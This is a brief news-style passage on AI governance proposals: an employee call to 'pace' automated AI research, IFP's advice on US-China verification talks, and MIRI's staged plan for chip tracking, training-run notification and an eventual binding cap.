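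In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. MIRI expects governments to move in stages. In its plan, the United States and China would first track their own chips and share limited information, then notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together before agreeing to any binding cap.
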